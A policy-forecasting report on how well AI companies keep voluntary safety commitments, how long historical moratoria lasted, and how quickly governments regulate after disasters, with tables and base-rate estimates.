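Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted every good practice already in use at any company would score 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

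### Promises to stop

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise after 29 months, on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

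Some observers regard this as a broken commitment, and some conclude that no lab's safety promises deserve trust, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does include regular risk reports and external review, which could make the company's conduct easier to check but do not oblige it to stop.

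Other companies have also weakened or missed their promises.

| Company | Promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing any model whose risks stay above a set level | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| xAI | February 2025: revise its draft framework within three months | August 2025: published the revision about three months late |
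| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if protections fall behind capabilities | February 2026: dropped |
| Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | May 2024: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | June 2026: still no full framework |

OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules when it likes. A company can therefore avoid formally breaking its policy by changing it first. METR's list of *Published company policies* now includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so a forecasting question should specify which version counts.

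In the newest broad assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover safety practices in general, so they are not a compliance rate. But the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI now support the option of a pause if rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

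Companies do sometimes act against their commercial interests. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its models, at about the same time as it dropped its pause pledge. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after staff rated a model's hacking ability "Critical" under the company's own framework. If the report is right, this pause is the clearest case so far of a company stopping because its policy required it. A brief halt or a lost contract still hurts a company less than an open-ended pause, which could make it fall behind the leaders.

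### Three different rates

The rate at which companies keep voluntary commitments could mean how often they sign a code, how often they meet its terms in the first years, or how often they keep a promise once it becomes costly.

| Outcome | Evidence | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI company signs a code that a government promotes | 7 of the 9 companies in the index signed at Seoul | 75–95% |
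| A signatory visibly meets a given term within two years | 53% of the White House indicators, 60% of the Seoul frameworks | 50–60% |
| A promise to stop survives three years unchanged, with no law behind it | 0 of 4 pause pledges | 10–30% |

The signing rate depends heavily on the denominator. Only about 130 of 1,500 US chemical firms, or 9%, belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, although they owned about a third of the facilities. Governments rarely reveal which companies refused to sign AI codes, so the known cases are mostly successes. Some refusals are public, such as Meta's decision in July 2025 not to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

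The third range is the least certain. With no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 17% chance that the next pledge will be kept. But the four cases are not independent, because each company can cite its rivals' conduct as a reason to relax its own rules. The rate also covers only the companies under the most competitive pressure. Smaller developers may find it easier to keep such a pledge, since they are less likely to build a model that triggers it. Even so, the range is well below the 40–65% for states keeping difficult promises to one another.

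The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will soon provide more evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

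Hiring an auditor is cheap and easy to verify, so each company's chance of doing it on time should be well above the usual 50–60%. But if each of the six companies has an independent 90% chance, the chance that all of them meet the deadline is only 0.9⁶, or 53%.

### Do codes delay binding law or prepare for it?

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two American voluntary codes from the 2010s. One is the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2014. Three years later a presidential order required federal agencies to use it, and budget officials could cut the technology funding of those that did not. Several states then gave companies that followed such standards a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for most private companies.

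The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as a voluntary code, which the Obama administration announced in 2012 and intended to turn into law. The administration drafted a bill in 2015, but both industry and privacy groups criticised it, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's ability to impose the cybersecurity framework on its own agencies and suppliers, whereas privacy rules for the whole economy needed Congress.

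GovAI describes AI companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published its first framework. By then several companies had frameworks, so requiring one by law was a smaller change for them than it would have been in 2023.

Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work?* notes that critics of voluntary programmes often see them as an obstacle to stricter rules. The 2026 accord gives this view some support. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. The video game industry also avoided a federal ratings law after it created its own system.

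It is hard to tell whether a code prevented a law, because most proposed laws fail whether or not companies have signed a code. When a law did follow a code, legislators might have passed it anyway. A forecaster should therefore adjust the probability of a law only slightly when companies sign a new commitment, upwards if the government can write the terms into its own contracts, and downwards if the commitment persuades legislators to drop a bill they were about to pass.

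A law based on a voluntary code can also leave companies free to change their promises. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. But developers may revise the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect.

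## How long do moratoria last, and how do they end?

Among twelve well-known moratoria, the median length was a little over three years. Most of those that ended did so by agreement or law, and only two broke down. The typical moratorium is probably much shorter, because most are local pauses that few outsiders hear about. In the United States, towns and counties now adopt them often, but states rarely do.

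The AI companies' pledges to pause were promises to start a moratorium if certain conditions arose. The cases below are moratoria that actually began.

### Twelve cases

| Activity | Start | End | Length | Who had to stop | What enforced it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building battleships | Feb 1922 | Dec 1936 | 14 years 11 months | Five naval powers | Treaty | Expired |
| Nuclear tests, first halt | Nov 1958 | Sept 1961 | 2 years 10 months | US, UK, Soviet Union | Fear that rivals would resume | Broken |
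| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Feb 1975 | 7 months | Scientists worldwide | Peer pressure | Lifted |
| Commercial whaling | Jan 1986 | Still running | 40 years 11 months | Members of the International Whaling Commission | Treaty | – |
| Nuclear tests, second halt | Oct 1992 | Still running | 34 years 2 months | US and other major nuclear powers | National policy | – |
| EU approvals of modified crops | Oct 1998 | May 2004 | 5 years 7 months | Companies seeking approval | Member states' votes | Lifted |
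| US taxes on internet access | Oct 1998 | Feb 2016 | 17 years 4 months | States and cities | Federal law | Made permanent |
| Making bird flu more transmissible | Jan 2012 | Jan 2013 | 1 year | Leading flu researchers | Their own promise | Lifted |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | Oct 2014 | Dec 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Researchers with federal grants | Control of funding | Lifted |
| Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Dec 2015 | Nov 2018 | 2 years 11 months | Scientists worldwide | Professional norms | Broken |
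| Facial recognition in California police body cameras | Jan 2020 | Jan 2023 | 3 years | Police in the state | State law | Expired |
| Permits for large data centres in New York | July 2026 | Still running | 5 months | Developers | Executive order | – |

All four lifted moratoria ended with new safeguards. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014, and resumed once it had a procedure for reviewing risky projects. The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998 without a formal decision. In 1999 several member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing these crops. The first new approval came a month after those rules began to apply.

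Of the two that expired, California's had a three-year term that legislators did not renew. The battleship moratorium lapsed after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and Britain laid down two new battleships the day after the lapse.

The moratorium on gene-edited pregnancies rested on a statement from an international summit in December 2015, which called such pregnancies irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but the case shows that a single laboratory can break a worldwide moratorium if it can do the work alone.

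Only one of the twelve became permanent, the federal moratorium on new state and local taxes on internet access. Congress first imposed it for three years, extended it repeatedly, and removed the time limit in 2016. It is a closer precedent for the proposed federal bar on state AI laws than for a pause in AI development, because that bar would also have suspended states' power to act. Permanence is also a concern for opponents of an AI pause, such as Matthew Barnett, who has warned that a pause could become indefinite.

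Moratoria often outlast their official terms. Six of the twelve began with a stated term that has since run out, and five of those six lasted longer. The flu researchers promised to pause for 60 days and stopped for a year. The battleship moratorium, which was meant to last ten years, and the current American halt in nuclear testing, which began as a nine-month measure, also outlasted their terms.

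### A survival curve by hand

This analysis uses the same method as the earlier one for negotiations. New York's data centre pause is right-censored, because it is still in force after five months. That is shorter than any completed moratorium lasted, so the pause drops out of the calculation before the first ending, leaving eleven cases.

| Time since the start | In force just before | Ended | Share still in force |
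|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 year | 10 | 1 | 82% |
| 2 years 10 months | 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 years 11 months | 8 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 years | 7 | 1 | 55% |
| 3 years 2 months | 6 | 1 | 45% |
| 5 years 7 months | 5 | 1 | 36% |
| 14 years 11 months | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| 17 years 4 months | 3 | 1 | 18% |

The median duration is 3 years 2 months. The whaling and nuclear testing moratoria are still in force, so the survival curve never reaches zero. Because there are only eleven cases, the 95% interval for the share still in force after three years is wide, from about 23% to 83%.

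The twelve moratoria were much more likely to end in any given year during their first five years than afterward. There were six endings in the first 39 years of combined exposure, or 0.15 per year, and three in the 88 years of exposure after the five-year mark, or 0.03 per year. Moratoria may become harder to end as people get used to them and the industries that opposed them shrink. The durable ones may also have been different from the start, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the rates alone.

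The results depend on a few coding decisions. Since December 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the US drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. If the table listed that ban instead of the scientists' worldwide norm, it would have one fewer broken moratorium and one more still in force, and the median would rise to 5 years 7 months. How to code the whaling moratorium is also debatable. Norway objected to it, so was not legally bound, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. Someone forecasting whether every whaling country would stop should count the moratorium as a failure within eight years, though this would not change the median.

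### Why famous cases mislead

The table overstates how long moratoria last, and probably also how often they outlast their official terms, because people remember the ones that lasted for decades, collapsed dramatically or concerned something frightening. Historians don't write about a county that stopped issuing building permits for six months, adopted new rules and started issuing them again.

Sampling only moratoria that are in force today also overrepresents long ones. Suppose that every year governments start one moratorium that lasts a year and another that lasts twenty. Half of all new moratoria are short, but at any moment twenty long ones and only one short one are in force. A researcher who sampled from those in force would conclude that about 95% of moratoria last twenty years.

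A random sample would require a list of every moratorium that began in a given period, including the unremarkable ones. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list across different subjects. As rough starting estimates, a national or international moratorium that has already begun has an 80% chance of lasting at least one year, a 55% chance of lasting three and a 40% chance of lasting five. The chances are lower for a voluntary moratorium between rivals.

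### Recombinant DNA: a pause with a way out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Because the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some of them worried that it might carry tumour-virus or antibiotic-resistance genes out of the laboratory.

On 26 July 1974, eleven leading researchers published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter urged caution about a third type but did not ask anyone to stop it. The deferral was to last until scientists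 had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976.

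The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level of protection. Physical protection ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Biological protection relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, no more than about one in 100 million of these bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the danger was small.

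Seven months is the time to the Asilomar decision. Counting to the guidelines of July 1976 would give two years.

### Nuclear tests: a pause without one

In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on other countries to do the same. That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that violations of a test ban were technically possible to detect. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

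Both sides then hurried to finish their tests. The United States held a series in Nevada that ended on 30 October, the day before the talks opened. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but the United States continued its halt.

The experts' agreement on detection did not last. TIME reported that the United States recalculated the results of an October 1958 underground explosion and found that existing instruments could not accurately detect underground blasts below about 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American negotiators wanted inspections on Soviet soil. Soviet leaders feared that inspections would expose how much they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban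 Treaty*.

The United States extended its promise not to test to the end of 1959. According to TIME, the Soviet Union responded that it would not test until another country did. In December, Eisenhower reported in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that fourteen months of talks had produced no satisfactory agreement. The United States now considered itself free to test, though it promised to announce any resumption in advance.

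For the next twenty months the halt depended mainly on each side's reluctance to be the first to end it. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Both sides faced pressure to resume testing (Burr and Montford 2003), and some officials in Washington wanted to test small battlefield weapons. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

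The biologists had agreed in advance what would allow them to restart, and safer bacteria and better laboratories gave them an option between stopping and carrying on as before. The nuclear powers had tied their halt to a treaty that depended on inspections one side would not accept. Waiting seven months delayed the biologists' work, but a government that waited while its rival tested in secret could lose a military advantage. We can't tell from only two cases which of these differences mattered most, but an AI pause between the United States and China would resemble the nuclear case in nearly all of them.

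### The present halt in nuclear testing

The second halt has lasted twelve times as long as the first, with no treaty in force to support it. One reason may be that the established nuclear powers had already learned much of what tests could teach them. The halt has since become less secure. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, since the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves. According to *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in knowledge.

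In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry warned that American preparations to resume nuclear testing threatened the moratorium (Sputnik Brasil, *Rússia alerta para preparativos dos EUA para retomar testes nucleares*, 2026). China faces allegations that it already tests in secret. The suspected method is "decoupling", in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). If the allegations are true, this moratorium counts as broken, and the survival curve overstates how long it lasted.

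### How often does a call produce a moratorium?

A table of moratoria leaves out proposals that were never adopted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in which it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company, xAI, within four months.

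The scientists who called for the moratoria of 1974 and 2012 were among the leaders of their fields, and they stopped their own experiments first. By contrast, most of those who signed the 2023 AI letter had no large training run to stop. A 2019 proposal in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies, which needed governments to act, also failed to produce a formal one. Together with the 2015 statement on embryos, these calls suggest that a moratorium is more likely to take hold when the people asking for it can stop the work themselves. They can't give a success rate, because nobody keeps a record of the calls that were forgotten.

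### Data centres: the towns

The American dispute over data centres provides a much better denominator. Residents object to the electricity and water these buildings use, and many have asked local governments to stop approving them while officials write new rules. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) used local government meeting records to follow these requests from January to early September 2026. It found discussion of a moratorium in 1,030 jurisdictions. Of these, 270 had adopted one, another 25 had extended an existing one, and nine had rejected a proposal.

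| Denominator | Jurisdictions | Share with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone raised the idea in a meeting | 1,030 | 29% |
| Officials took a concrete step | 632 | 47% |
| Officials adopted, extended or rejected one | 304 | 97% |

The first two rates understate the final success rate, because hundreds of proposals are still under discussion. The last overstates it, because ideas that officials quietly drop never reach a vote. The counts are also approximate, since a company that sells this kind of monitoring used a language model to sort the records, and the numbers for each stage add up to more than 632.

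Other trackers find far fewer cases. A July 2026 Bipartisan Policy Center report identified 54 local moratoria, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 attempts, most of them successful and only three listed as failures. It also cites a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 approved moratoria in Georgia alone, so both national lists are probably far from complete. The number is rising fast across trackers. One listed eight in May 2025 and 78 a year later, Tom's Hardware reported.

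Most local moratoria last 6 to 18 months, and Adhikari found that 12 months was the most common initial term. This is much shorter than the median for the famous cases. At least 88 jurisdictions cited a neighbour's moratorium as a model or a reason to act, so the adoptions are far from independent.

Most of these moratoria have not reached the end of their first term, so it is too early to calculate how often each kind of ending occurs. By September, five places had repealed theirs and three had let them expire. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing new regulations, which is how a moratorium is meant to end. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million. In Monterey Park, California, by contrast, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban in June, which only another public vote can undo.

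### Data centres: the states

Statewide proposals have done much worse. At least 15 states had considered one by July 2026, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Legislatures in two of them, Maine and New York, passed a bill, but neither bill became law.

Maine's moratorium bill would have paused data center projects of more than 20 megawatts during a study of their effects (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). In December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*, 2026).

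New York's legislature approved a one-year data-centre moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul's office thought the bill needed more work. On 14 July 2026 Hochul signed an executive order instead. It suspends environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes standards. New York had not attracted many of the largest data centres, so it had less to lose from the order than Virginia or Texas would have had.

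One success in 15 is a rate of 7%, or zero if the forecasting question requires a statute. Some of the other proposals could still pass, so the final rate may be higher. A town can block a building without affecting the industry much, since the developer can go elsewhere. A state gives up more jobs and tax revenue, and a country that paused AI development would give up even more. The state rate is therefore a better starting point than the local rate for forecasting a national AI pause, though it is probably still too high.

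### Does a policy last once it passes?

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that Americans decided in close referendums since 1900. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

The study compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. Proposals that win or lose by a point or two should be similar on average, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote's result. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers had passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades.

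Freitas-Groff attributes this to people losing interest. Public interest in an issue peaks at the referendum, and afterwards neither side has enough energy to reopen it. This helps an ordinary law survive, because the law stays in force until someone repeals it. But if everyone loses interest in a moratorium with an end date, it expires, as California's did.

A temporary measure also lapses unless it is renewed. If each renewal has an independent 80% chance of passing, only 41% of moratoria will survive four renewals. The 40-point effect is therefore a poor guide for a six-month or three-year AI pause. It is more relevant to a moratorium with no end date or one that legislators have made permanent. Even then it may be too high, because Freitas-Groff found somewhat less persistence for policies that attracted a lot of attention, and AI will probably keep attracting it.

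### Technologies that nobody built

Governments and companies sometimes hold back a technology without a moratorium. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that they delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

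Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is, because weapons that exist are far more memorable than weapons that don't. When people do learn of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

Most of these examples have no denominator, but nuclear weapons have an approximate one. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so about 70% of the programmes stopped before that point. That rate is surprisingly high for such a powerful weapon. However, the leading powers did not stop, many of the countries that did had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some of the programmes never got beyond discussion.

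The main objection to this evidence is that many of the technologies were unprofitable or impractical anyway, so giving them up took little restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas accepts that this explains some cases but argues that in a few others, governments were responding to risks, treaties or public pressure.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases where the potential benefits were clearly large: nuclear power, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. Reflecting sunlight might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But the benefits would be spread across the world, so no company or government could collect most of them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong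 resistance to temptation.

The same objection weakens these cases as precedents for AI, because developers can sell access to their models and keep much of the gain. Maas also points out that restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed years of work before it produced anything useful, or when a single institution controlled it. AI has several competing developers and yields useful products at every stage.

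## How much faster do governments act after a shock?

In several famous cases, governments made binding rules between five weeks and eleven months after a disaster, although new rules on a technology usually take years. Many other disasters led to no new rule, and nobody seems to have measured how often a disaster produces one.

An average rate can be misleading if laws come in bursts. A legislature that passes four laws on a subject in forty years averages one per decade, but two of the four may have come soon after accidents. The average is then too high for a quiet year and too low for the months after an accident.

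### The fast cases

| Shock | Binding rule | Days between | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flash crash" in US shares, 6 May 2010 | Regulator approves trading pauses, 10 June 2010 | 35 | A regulator with the necessary powers |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 26 April 1986 | Treaty on notification takes effect, 27 October 1986 | 184 | Voluntary guidelines |
| First reports of sulfanilamide deaths, 11 October 1937 | US drug safety law, 25 June 1938 | 257 | A five-year-old bill |
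| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 26 April 1986 | Treaty on assistance takes effect, 26 February 1987 | 306 | Voluntary guidelines |
| First warning about thalidomide, 15 November 1961 | US drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 329 | A bill losing support |

In September and October 1937, more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. A Tennessee company had dissolved a useful drug in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. It had tested the flavour but not the safety, and no law required safety tests (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" on the label wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

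The 1938 law took less than nine months from the first reports of deaths. But the bill had languished in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, and by 1937 its supporters and opponents had resolved most of their arguments.

Thalidomide, a sedative that some doctors recommended for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Most of the victims were outside the United States because the FDA had never approved the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to the birth defects to revive it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed the bill about three months later. It required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, so the disaster helped to pass an efficacy requirement even though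 the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

The Chernobyl treaties were even faster relative to other treaties of their kind. Governments adopted both five months after the accident, while the median for many-party talks is about six years. The treaty on notification took effect a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The treaty on assistance needed only three ratifications to take effect, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Negotiators also had a head start because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

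### Quick rules are often narrow

The Chernobyl treaties require governments to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and make it easier to send help. They set no safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

The response to the flash crash also began with a small step. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and then quickly recovered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved its first new rules 35 days later, which stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body had drafted (SEC, 2010). The rules required exchanges to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The SEC initially applied them only to companies in the S&P 500 index, then in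 September extended them to about 1,000 companies and some funds.

In May 2012 the SEC approved a broader system that prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). The delay after the flash crash is either five weeks or almost 25 months, depending on which rule a forecasting question counts.

The two American drug laws were broad and passed quickly, but legislators had been working on them for years. A forecaster who expects a broad law soon after a shock should check whether a draft already exists.

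### Shocks that produced no rule

A list of disasters that led to laws is biased because it omits the disasters that didn't. Before the sulfanilamide deaths, another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people, and a painkiller called cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage. The head of the FDA cited both in 1937 as reasons to change the law, but neither had been enough to get the bill passed.

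Of the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Germany's parliament voted within four months of Fukushima to close the country's reactors, but the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety considered a binding amendment and in 2015 settled for a declaration with no legal force.

Having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee that it will pass. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

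Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* reviews three centuries of English and American rules on trading shares and government debt, and finds that most major ones came right after crashes. Banner argues that too many people oppose restrictions while they are profiting from a rising market, and that much of this opposition disappears when prices fall. The historical pattern is easy to misread as evidence that a crash usually leads to regulation, but it could hold even if most crashes led to no new rules.

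Banner's dates let us estimate part of the second rate. Prices in eighteenth-century England fell during six periods, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all of them except 1758–62. Five out of six is a high rate, but it counts proposals, which are much more common than laws. Even when a law follows, "right after" can mean years later. Congress passed the first federal securities act more than three years after the crash of 1929.

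The broadest test of whether disasters change policy is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which studied 85 countries using data on 10,976 floods, storms and other natural hazard events. Governments had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then checked whether scores rose more in countries where disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent or severe by their own standards.

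Disaster severity had a very weak, slightly negative relationship with policy improvement, whether severity was measured by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Yet 63 of the 85 countries (74%) reported some improvement. Someone who studied only countries that had just suffered a disaster would probably have seen policy improve in most of them and credited the disaster.

The study is weaker evidence about binding law. Governments graded themselves, the activities included education and planning, and a single new statute might barely change a country's average score. Floods and storms are also familiar, so governments may learn less from them than from the first serious accident with a new technology.

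### From attention to law

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) limits the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. A potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

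If researchers include only events that attracted attention, they leave out similar events that people ignored and overestimate how much a disaster affects how quickly governments act. A fair count would select events using a measure available on the day, such as the number of deaths.

Birkland gives no rate at which focusing events lead to laws, and warns that they don't guarantee any change. In Birkland's account, an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but cannot create a new policy by itself. A disaster mainly gets a problem recognised. John Kingdon, whose work Birkland builds on, argued that policy changes when a recognised problem coincides with an available solution and a favourable political climate.

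Attention fades after a shock, so supporters of a new law try to act while the public is alarmed, and opponents try to delay it until people start to discuss the costs. Birkland's earlier work looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, though some effects come and go faster and others take much longer.

Vivid pictures of a disaster can help supporters of government action. In *After Disaster*, a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland attributes much of the influence of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill to television pictures of oil in the Alaskan wilderness. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

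Several shocks may also prompt more government action than one. A later book by Birkland proposes that governments learn from disasters by accumulating experience, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American accounting rules, fits this idea because it passed amid scandals at several companies, including Enron and WorldCom, as *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* notes. President Bush signed it 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy but only 35 days after WorldCom admitted false accounting. A forecaster who counted only from WorldCom's admission would greatly overestimate how fast Congress can act.

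### ChatGPT as a shock

People who expect a shock to bring about AI regulation often have a disaster in mind. At a 2026 conference in Dublin, one speaker compared possible AI shocks with the sinking of the *Titanic*, according to IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026). (The *Titanic* is a mixed precedent. Governments agreed on a treaty on safety at sea 21 months later, but the First World War prevented it from taking effect.)

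The largest recorded burst of AI regulation so far followed a product launch, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the 2026 study of regulatory lags for six AI milestones, AI regulatory events, binding or not, rose almost sevenfold, from 0.15 a month before the release to 1.00 a month afterwards.

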